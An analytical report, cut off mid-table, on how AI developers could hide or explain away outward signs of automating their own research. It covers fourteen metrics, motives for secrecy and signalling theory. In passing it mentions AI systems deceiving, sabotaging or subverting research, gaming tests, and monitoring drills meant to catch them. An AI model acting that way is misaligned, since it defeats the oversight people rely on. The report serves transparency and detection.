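# How easily an AI developer could hide or explain away outward signs that it is automating its research

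## What research automation is and what outsiders can see of it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It can cover a small part of the job, as when a researcher asks a chatbot to find a bug, or most of it, as when a company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) propose, run and interpret experiments. In this report, "developers" means the companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three aim to automate their own research.

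The idea of automating AI research is much older than today's AI companies. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once somebody built a machine smarter than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two more mundane present-day worries. People inside a company may lose control of research that AI carries out, and everybody else may have less time to react to the results.

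Regulators, journalists and investors see little of this work directly. They depend on what developers choose to tell them and on outward signs. An outward sign is anything observable from outside a company that is more likely if AI does much of its research. A developer could hide a sign by keeping it from appearing, or explain it away by attributing it to an ordinary cause. The signs are hard to interpret because the ordinary cause will often be the true one.

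### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages. In the first, researchers come up with ideas, such as a new training technique or a reason why a model misbehaves, and decide which of many candidates deserve expensive computer time. Automating this stage means having AI systems generate, filter and rank the candidates. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

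Experiment design comes next, which in practice means writing and debugging code and assembling data for training or testing. AI has made a lot of progress here. Toner and colleagues report that one developer's employee was using in-house AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, in which future models would learn by trial and error. He could have built only a fraction of them himself.

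Running an experiment can mean just starting a program, or spreading a job over many machines and stepping in when it goes wrong. Automating this stage means having agents launch, watch and repair the jobs. Anthropic gives each new version of its model, Claude, the same exercise, which resembles a small research loop. Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible without breaking it. The link blog skybrian-links quotes the company as reporting an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic sets the goal in advance, so the exercise does not measure whether Claude can choose a goal worth pursuing.

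Analysis then turns results into the next round of ideas. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs.

The work is also divided between research engineers, who write code, monitor runs and build datasets, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, set priorities and allocate computing time. At the time of the CSET workshop in July 2025, AI was most useful for the engineers' tasks. Full automation would require AI to do the scientists' tasks as well, and Toner and colleagues warn that data on its progress at those tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation arrives.

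### Compute, inference and internal deployment

Automated research requires computing capacity, which the industry calls compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines compute as the processing power, hardware and capacity that AI systems need for development and operation. People measure it in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations, electrical power or money. Developers use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which means running the trained model. They run models for paying customers and for their own staff and agents. An AI system doing research therefore uses chips for as long as it works, in addition to any its experiments use.

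Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on systems available only to the organisation that built them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence, because developers publish so little about the practice. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues attribute to caution. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

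These cases are old, but the practice has continued. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both in use inside their companies before the public could use them. The important quantity for an outsider is the internal-external gap, which is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. The number of months between internal use and release is a poor measure of this gap, because if research doubles in speed, the same six-month delay covers twice as much progress.

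### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Outsiders can learn that developers are automating their research from the developers' own announcements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading company.

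By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. Each of the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

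An agent's running time does not measure its output. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Anthropic uses a different measure, a set of levels from the research group Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues give the company's figures for August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work is at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

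It is harder to measure how much all this speeds up progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR, an independent evaluator, then spent August to October inside the company with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic's models were now probably improving about twice as fast on clearly specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. Eighty percent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides it, so METR's estimate roughly agrees with Anthropic's.

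AI can write a high share of a developer's code while speeding up its research only modestly. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that also applies to research, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the gain for the whole. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The researcher's work as a whole then goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Human review of code has become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

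Experts disagree about how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up research. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and offers a guess that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. A company could therefore report its productivity survey honestly and still leave readers with quite different ideas of how fast its research is moving.

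So outsiders know that AI developers are automating research, but a developer could still hide how much it has automated, how fast automation is advancing, and how strong its unreleased models are.

### Fourteen metrics and who can produce them

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects, and consider how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. They name only two as feasible starting points for third parties working from public sources. Outside evaluators can also test any model they can access, usually a released one. All other information is in the company's own records.

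| Who can produce a figure | Metric | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, from public sources | Researcher headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and how unequal their output is |
| | Distribution of compute | Shares going to training, experiments, internal inference and customers |
| Outsiders, mostly for released models | Tests of AI research skill | Performance on tasks such as replicating papers |
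| | Human-AI comparisons | AI alone against people alone and mixed teams |
| | Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or game a test |
| | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| The company | Oversight drills | How often monitoring catches an AI system told to subvert research |
| | Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of use and time saved |
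| | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run |
| | Researcher time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI |
| | Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review |
| | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research |
| | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending |
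| | Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval |

The two metrics that outsiders can observe have serious weaknesses. Headcount is fairly easy to see, through sites such as LinkedIn, but hard to interpret. It may fall because of a funding squeeze or a change of strategy. Worse, Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive, so headcount could hold steady or even grow while agents take over most of the tasks.

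The distribution of compute is a more direct sign. If agents were doing more of the research, we would expect internal inference to grow relative to inference for customers. But public estimates are based on how much a company spends, and they don't show in detail how the chips are used. For example, OpenAI has reported that it restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, after preliminary evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class experiments in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. The allotment for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop, so an observer who could see only the total would have noticed almost no change.

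Companies also guard their compute figures closely. Chan and colleagues rate only two metrics as highly sensitive without qualification: the distribution of compute and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. They rate benchmark results and staff surveys as having low sensitivity, partly because good results help with marketing and recruiting, and a company can leave out weak ones. The public is therefore likely to hear mostly about the least revealing measures. Many of the metrics also lag behind events, and a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues propose having independent third parties corroborate what companies report.

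### What the public record depends on

The closed-door CSET workshop brought together people from developers, government, academia and civil society. Much of its list of indicators overlaps with the fourteen metrics, including research spending, benchmarks and measures of efficiency. It adds some that outsiders would very much want: the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff hand to AI, the appearance of new kinds of work that only people can do, researchers' impressions, and the gap between internal and released models. The workshop also suggested a more precise way to interpret employment changes. A developer that lays off junior engineers while hiring research scientists may be expecting to automate the engineers' work soon and the scientists' work later. This sign could still come late, because a company may sideline its staff well before it changes whom it hires and fires.

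Toner and colleagues mark the internal-external gap and researchers' impressions as especially feasible to collect, though collecting them requires the company's cooperation. They find that the public record depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They give several reasons: companies have little incentive to spend resources gathering the data, some of the data are commercially sensitive, and a company may release data selectively to support a story that attracts investors. In the worst case they consider possible, research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

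The public record has grown a good deal since that report came out in January 2026. An early release by Anthropic (2025) drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, and by the following autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing measurements of what their agents did. But the releases are still voluntary, and each company picks its own measures and dates, so readers cannot compare OpenAI's 3.1 agent days with Anthropic's 26% to tell which company is further along. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track their progress publicly, but for now it reserves the right to protect proprietary information.

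Outside review helps where a company allows it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, a criticism few other outside readers could have made with any confidence. METR thought the staff survey behind the section offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions.

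### The outward signs

Sarma and colleagues want developers to monitor their own automation in a standard way, and warn that inferring it from indirect signals "would be far less reliable". They are surely right about that comparison. But an outsider without access to such monitoring has only the company's statements and the indirect signals, and needs the signals to check the statements. Six kinds are worth examining, each with a plausible link to automation:

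- **Usage limits.** Research agents and paying customers compete for inference capacity. A developer that gives more of it to its agents has less to sell, and may cap what customers can use.
- **Job cuts.** As agents take over coding and the monitoring of experiments, a developer needs fewer people for those tasks, and may lay staff off or stop hiring juniors.
- **Fewer papers.** A published method can speed up a rival's agents as well as its researchers. The more a developer's lead rests on methods that agents can put to use at once, the more it loses by publishing them.
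- **Release timing.** Faster research should bring new models sooner or make each one a bigger improvement. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research would produce the opposite pattern, with longer waits or smaller steps.
- **Computing contracts.** More agents running more experiments need more chips. A developer that rents them leaves traces with its counterparties, the cloud providers, landlords, chip suppliers and lenders on the other side of its contracts.
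- **Sites and power.** Chips need buildings, cooling and electricity, so a large expansion involves construction and connections to the grid. These reveal roughly how much capacity exists, though not whether it is serving customers, training a model or running research agents.

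## Why a company might hide its progress or advertise it

Before interpreting a usage limit or a round of job cuts, an observer needs to estimate how likely developers are to hide their progress. If they rarely do, the company's own explanation is usually right, and it takes strong evidence to overturn it. Nobody can count successful concealments, so the estimate has to rest on companies' motives and past behavior.

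### Motives for secrecy, and what pulls against them

Some people who study AI risk worry that a company could go through an intelligence explosion in secret, perhaps within a few months. They think this is somewhat unlikely, but give four reasons why a company might want to do this.

The company might fear that news of AI rapidly improving itself could cause a panic about jobs or catastrophe, and that its own government might respond by ordering a slowdown or nationalising the company. Anthropic is already in conflict with the Trump administration and listed that conflict among the risks to its investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). But a company that keeps quiet gives up influence over the rules. Officials listen to developers because developers seem to know what is coming, and a developer maintains that impression by talking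 about it.

Secrecy could also protect against theft by rival states. A government that stole a system capable of automating AI research could use it to catch up quickly, so a company might secure its systems and say as little as possible. The risk of theft justifies guarding the model and the methods behind it, but it is a weak reason to hide that the automation exists. Anthropic could announce that Claude leads 26% of its research and development without giving anyone the means to copy it, and the announcement brought prestige.

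A third worry is commercial rivals. If the first company to automate its research wins everything, evidence that one company is close may make the others spend more rather than give up. Hiring, however, gives a company a reason to advertise its progress, because good researchers can earn a decent salary in many places and tend to prefer a company known for important work. A developer might still hide how far ahead it was, but it could hardly hide what it was attempting, because the general plan is already public. The Information reported that OpenAI sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor, and that researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

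The fourth motive is that a company with automated researchers might need its customers less. It could keep its best model for its own research, sell a weaker and cheaper one, and use most of its chips to develop the next generation. This motive matters more than the other three because it weakens the main reason for openness, which is that companies have to show what they have built to make sales and raise money.

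### Paying for secret research

AI developers need a great deal of money from investors. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that even massive revenue was not keeping pace with the AI giants' spending. Investors care about users and revenue, and it is hard for a developer to show them many users of a product it has not publicized.

Those who think secrecy is feasible answer that private investors have paid for enormous projects before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia about $54 billion. They guess that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, but they find anything from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate. Meanwhile, the company could earn money from its weaker models, or sell limited access to better ones to a few rich industries such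 as quantitative finance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, which is more than the top of the $10–100 billion range. The company spent about $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. At that pace, the remaining cash would pay for more than six years of this compute.

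But the company has also promised to buy far more capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, which would use up the company's cash in just under three years if sales stopped. The bills will not arrive evenly and the company also has salaries to pay, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, it could probably survive several months without sales, and an intelligence explosion might take no longer than that. The need for capital is therefore a much better safeguard against a long secret project than against a short one that starts with the money already in the bank and the chips already running.

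Customers would find it much harder to notice that Anthropic was withholding a better Claude than to notice that Claude had disappeared. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months. For now Anthropic seems to want more customers, since it spent over $3 billion on marketing in half a year.

### Whether the past is a good guide

Sceptics point out that developers have so far mostly made their progress public, and expect this to continue. They also doubt that secrecy would be worthwhile. Cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and rivals slightly behind can copy the leader, so a lead may be worth less than it seems. A sudden leap would most likely come from one of the largest companies, and if only one or two could make it, governments would know which companies to watch.

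People who take the possibility of secrecy seriously reply that progress can be smooth inside a company but look abrupt from outside. If each release comes after a fixed delay, the gap between a company's internal and public models widens as research accelerates, even if nobody decides to hide anything. They add that competition has not stopped investors from putting vast sums into the most advanced models, and that several companies could each try to accelerate in secret at the same time. They also expect AI workers to leak less than human ones.

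For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument. A developer that withheld a model while its competitors sold something just as good would lose customers, so close competition tends to push developers to release their models. But a company whose second-best model beat everyone else's best could keep its top model to itself and lose few customers. Developers' record of openness also comes from years when they badly needed recruits, investors and customers, so it is poor evidence of how a company that no longer needed them would behave.

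### What developers disclosed in 2026

In 2026 the leading developers said much more about automation than they had to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In June Anthropic published internal data, including that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. In September it added that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from none in February, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company urged its rivals to publish similar metrics regularly, using a public method that would let people compare them, which suggests that it was not planning to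 stop disclosing its own progress.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, on October 26. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In June, the company had used the same phrase for a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. A company that raises money on this promise can hardly deny that it is automating its research, but it could still hide setbacks or how soon it expects to succeed.

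Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2. Rijo quotes a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, adds that Anthropic had not yet judged any current model to be over the threshold. It also had no plans to let Claude design and build future models without substantial human oversight.

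The October version did not include full third-quarter results, and some people accused Anthropic of deliberately hiding them. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare them properly and expected to see them in the next amendment. That amendment did include them, along with an operating loss of $567 million.

About 1,337 people, including senior staff of all the major Western developers, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The people with the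 most to lose from government interference drew the government's attention to automated research and asked for a way to slow it down, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if fear of regulation were guiding them.

However, they did not offer to slow down alone, and the signatories described intense competitive pressure against doing so. An actual pause would also give companies more reason to hide their progress. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's June essay, quotes the company's warning that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly carried on while the others stopped might inherit the lead. If governments ever impose a pause, observers should expect much more concealment than they had reason to expect in 2026.

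### Reasons to exaggerate

Disclosing progress makes a developer look valuable as well as open. The Information reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", raised $650 million, and that Inherent, another company pursuing self-improvement, raised $50 million. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June essay and called for an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A columnist in the Miami Herald wrote that the company's safety message and its push for growth "run on the same calendar". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* raised the possibility of "marketing hype and bluster".

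Other critics suspected a plan to bring in regulation that would hold back competitors. Motives are hard to establish from the outside, and a company may have several. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, observes that an AI lab is rarely a single actor, and that marketers and lawyers work alongside researchers who want to build the next model and people who sincerely worry about the future.

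The data are easier to criticize. The State of Brand objects that Anthropic collected the key figures itself, that outsiders cannot reproduce them, and that the caveats get dropped as the headline numbers spread. An eightfold increase in code also does not mean an eightfold increase in research. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The agent could handle the engineering, but the authors rejected both of its papers, saying that the experiments were poorly motivated and that neither paper contributed anything new. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have since replaced that one. Even so, a company could truthfully report an enormous increase in code while its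 agents were still failing at original research.

Exaggeration also helps protect real secrets, even when nobody intends it to. Scientific American covered the June essay under the words "Critics aren’t convinced", and a truthful report of a much larger acceleration might meet the same response. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 have transformed their research with AI, and 18 of those announce it. If 8 of the other 80 falsely claim the same, 18 of the 26 announcements are true, or about 69%. If 48 of the 80 do, only 18 of 66 are true, or about 27%, and a sensible reader would doubt the honest companies even though their behavior hasn't changed.

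For this reason, the warning in the November amendment deserves more weight than the June figures. It may appeal to investors as evidence of a technical lead, but it also gives them reason to expect safety rules that could delay products, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. However, the wording weakens the warning, because saying that it "may imminently" cross a threshold commits the company to little.

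### What would tip the balance

At the end of 2026, each leading developer is quite likely to be hiding something about how much of its research is automated, though not that it is automating research. Companies in every industry keep such details from competitors. This estimate should change if the reasons for openness weaken or the penalties for candour grow.

| Change in circumstances | Why it favours secrecy | What an outsider might see |
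|---|---|---|
| The company no longer needs new investors | It can pay for research from cash, or from one patient backer | It cancels a share sale or funding round without cutting its spending |
| Its second-best model beats its rivals' best | Holding back the best model costs few customers | Modest releases and less marketing, but steady revenue |
| Agents do the work of new recruits | It no longer needs a public reputation in order to hire | Fewer vacancies and less publicity aimed at researchers |
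| The government wants the technology for national security | Military projects are secret by default | Models that go only to government users, and officials who stop commenting |
| A pause or a legal limit on automation takes effect | Admitting progress now brings penalties | The company redefines or drops a metric that it used to publish |

Each of these observations could have an ordinary explanation. A company may cancel a share sale because the market has fallen, or drop a metric because it has found a better one. Several of them together would be harder to explain, especially if spending on compute kept rising. A dropped metric is probably the easiest to spot, now that Anthropic has published figures for February and August and asked others to do the same. If the share of work that Claude leads reached 60% and Anthropic then stopped reporting it, outsiders would at least know to ask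 why.

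## How to test whether a sign is hard to fake

A developer that caps its customers' usage or stops reporting a metric will usually give an ordinary reason, often a true one. To judge that reason, an observer needs to estimate how often a company with nothing to hide would do the same thing, and how much a company that is hiding something would have to give up to avoid doing it. Much of the theory behind these estimates dates from around 1970 and concerns rival governments and job applicants.

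### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked how one government can judge another's intentions when both know that governments lie. He divided the evidence into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a promise, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence the observer believes is tied to the other side's real abilities or intentions. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as either too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake.

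A chief executive's statement that AI does little of the company's research is a signal. The electricity that a data centre draws is an index, because chips can't run without it. Such an index can be nearly impossible to fake, but it measures computing and may reveal little about whether research is automated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power measurements may help to distinguish developing a model from running one. But research agents and paying customers both run finished models, so the two uses may look much alike on a power meter.

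Jervis also warned that governments manipulate indices once they know which ones their rivals watch. Companies could do the same. If journalists began to count a developer's vacancies for junior engineers, the company could leave old advertisements online at almost no cost. The most useful signs are therefore those that would stay expensive to suppress even if the company knew people were watching them.

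Whether an observer treats a sign as an index also depends on their theories. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of an official who believes that governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home. That official will treat social unrest in a rival country as an index of aggression, while a colleague who rejects the theory will ignore it. Similarly, somebody who expects automation to shrink the workforce will take job cuts at an AI developer seriously, but on Chan and colleagues' view of headcount, a developer could automate heavily without cutting anyone.

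Ideally, each kind of company would have a signal that no other kind could send. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the mathematical theory, calls this situation a verifiable information game. A developer that wanted to prove it had automated little would need evidence that a heavily automated company could not produce. Opening its internal records to an evaluator such as METR probably comes closest, and nothing that outsiders can see directly is nearly as good.

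### When a cost separates honest companies from pretenders

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) borrows Jervis's terms "index" and "signal" but uses them slightly differently. An index is an attribute a person cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is one a person can alter by spending money, time or effort, such as education. Spence asked when an employer can rely on a signal from a stranger who has reason to exaggerate.

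In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a bar, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker is left with 2 − *y*\* after reaching the bar, or 1 without any education. Faking therefore leaves that worker worse off if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so the bar must be higher than 1. The more productive workers will reach it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so it must also be lower than 2.

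If the bar is set at 1.5, a less productive worker who clears it to pass as more productive ends up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive worker who clears it ends up with 1.25. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by who clears the bar. This doesn't work with a bar of 0.5, because everyone clears it.

A signal is hard to fake if it costs pretenders more than it gains them but is still worthwhile for everyone else. Expense alone is not enough. *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* (Cronk, 2005) likewise points out that some honest signals cost little and that some costs do nothing to keep the sender honest. For example, a developer might spend a lot on a transparency report, but it would spend about the same on one that left out the important part.

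A developer hiding its automation has to suppress a true signal, rather than produce a false one like the pretender in Spence's model. The absence of a sign is therefore good evidence that a developer isn't automating its research only if suppressing that sign would hurt a secretive developer more than secrecy would help it.

The risk of discovery matters too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers how inspectors could find secret AI data centres under a future treaty. It assumes that a rational evader goes ahead only when *pF* < (1 − *p*)*G*, where *p* is the probability of getting caught, *F* the penalty if caught and *G* the gain if not. A company may also incur a cost *C*, such as lost sales, whether or not anyone finds out. Suppressing a sign is then worthwhile only if *C* + *pF* < (1 − *p*)*G*.

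Suppose secrecy would be worth $2 billion to a company and exposure would cost it $4 billion. If hiding has no other cost, it pays when the risk of exposure is below one in three. If hiding also means giving up $500 million in sales, the limit falls to one in four. An outsider will rarely know what secrecy is worth to a company, but can often make a decent guess at what hiding would cost.

Without a treaty, the penalty for faking a sign may be mostly damage to the company's reputation. Spence left reputation out of his hiring model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. A developer that publishes figures every few months can build a reputation, but faking the figures would damage it only if outsiders eventually learned the truth. Spence's employer learns how productive a worker is some time after hiring, but outsiders who misjudge how far a developer has automated its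 research may never find out, and could keep trusting a worthless sign for years.

### Masking and explaining away

A developer can hide a sign, or let it appear and explain it away. Military intelligence similarly distinguishes denial, which keeps the enemy from seeing something, from deception, which gives the enemy a false picture of it.

A developer may find it much easier to explain a sign away than to hide it. Suppose its research agents are using so much inference capacity that it would normally have to cap its customers' usage. To hide this sign, it has to keep serving those customers without a cap, either by buying more chips or by giving its agents less capacity. It could instead set the cap and publish a blog post attributing it to high demand.

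Outsiders can check the blog post against what suppliers and competitors report, and against what the company says six months later. If the company successfully masks the sign instead, outsiders have no claim to check and may have no reason to look.

An ordinary cause can also be real without being the main cause. A company might be slightly short of chips but set a cap mostly because its agents need the capacity. The shortage would then be a cover explanation, even though everything the company said about it was true.

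### How much a sign should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here, the two hypotheses are that a developer has automated far more of its research than it admits (heavy hidden automation) and that it has not. If a sign appears with probability 0.8 under heavy hidden automation and 0.1 otherwise, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and its absence has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

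If an observer starts out thinking that heavy hidden automation has a probability of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A sign that is 8 times as likely to appear at a company hiding heavy automation as at other companies raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. For example, among 1,000 companies, 100 would be hiding heavy automation, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the other 900, 90 would show it. So 80 of the 170 companies with the sign, or about 47%, would be hiding heavy automation.

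If the companies with something to hide mask the sign three times in four, only 20 of them show it instead of 80. Their share of all the companies showing the sign falls to 20 out of 110, or about 18%.

Now suppose there is no masking, but a real, ordinary cause, such as an industry-wide chip shortage, raises the probability that an innocent company shows the sign from 0.1 to 0.6. Then 540 innocent companies show it alongside the 80 guilty ones, so 80 of the 620 companies showing the sign, or about 13%, are guilty.

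| Situation | Chance of the sign under heavy hidden automation | Chance otherwise | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | 10% becomes, if present | 10% becomes, if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking, no ordinary cause | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Masking three times in four | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.89 | 18% | 9.0% |
| A real ordinary cause | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 13% | 5.3% |

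Masking does most of its damage to the value of a sign's absence. Without masking, an observer who looks for the sign and doesn't find it can lower the estimate from 10% to 2.4%, which is real reassurance. With masking, the estimate only falls to 9%. The sign's presence also becomes weaker evidence, but it still nearly doubles the estimate. (If companies masked the sign seven times in eight, it would be equally common in both groups, and observers should ignore it altogether.)

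An ordinary cause mainly weakens the evidence from a sign's presence, which now raises the estimate only from 10% to 13%. The sign's absence is still informative. For example, if chips are scarce everywhere and one developer has no usage limits, its agents are probably not using much of its capacity.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and in a real case they would be guesses. The 0.1 is easier to improve than the 0.8, because an observer can count how often developers capped usage before AI agents could do much research, or how often software companies that do no AI research cap it. If that frequency is 0.2, the ratio for the sign's presence falls from 8 to 4, and the estimate rises only to 31%. An observer can't do a similar count for the 0.8, since nobody has a list of companies that secretly automated their research.

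### What a company's own explanation is worth

The 13% estimate assumes that the shortage is real, but a company's claim of a shortage is weak evidence for one. Suppose that 95% of innocent companies would blame a shortage once the sign had appeared. Companies hiding heavy automation have a strong incentive to do the same, so suppose that 90% of them would. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers the estimate from 47% to about 46%.

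Yarhi-Milo applies the principle to governments, explaining that an action that costs nothing could come equally from a benign or a hostile state, so it carries no credible information about the state's plans. A small cost may not help much. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a costly signal can set an honest sender apart when the cost makes a bluffer unlikely to send it.

A company can make its explanation more credible by accepting a penalty if it turns out to be false. A 2023 CSET brief on AI calls this "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that would bring political, reputational or financial harm if broken. A specific claim about capacity in a securities filing works in a similar way. If the legal risk meant that only 60% of the companies with something to hide would make the claim, the estimate would fall from 47% to about 36%, which is a useful change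 but still well above 13%.

Independent evidence of another cause is much stronger. Suppliers might report late deliveries, or competitors that buy the same chips might set similar limits in the same month. The observer should check that the cause is large enough to explain the sign, began before it, and is independent of automation. If a company is short of chips because its research agents are using them, the shortage is real, but it is part of what the observer is trying to detect, so it should not lower the estimate at all.

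### The cost-of-suppression scale

A sign is harder to suppress the more a company must give up or risk to keep it from appearing or from being understood. The difficulty can be low, moderate or high. The cut-offs below are rough, and a finer scale would imply more precision than outsiders have.

| Cost | Cheap | Moderate | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under 1% of yearly research spending | 1–10% | Over 10% |
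| Lost sales | Under 1% of yearly revenue | 1–10% | Over 10% |
| Legal exposure | Silence, or a vague statement that breaks no rule | A misleading public claim that could bring a lawsuit or inquiry | A false statement in a securities filing or to a regulator |
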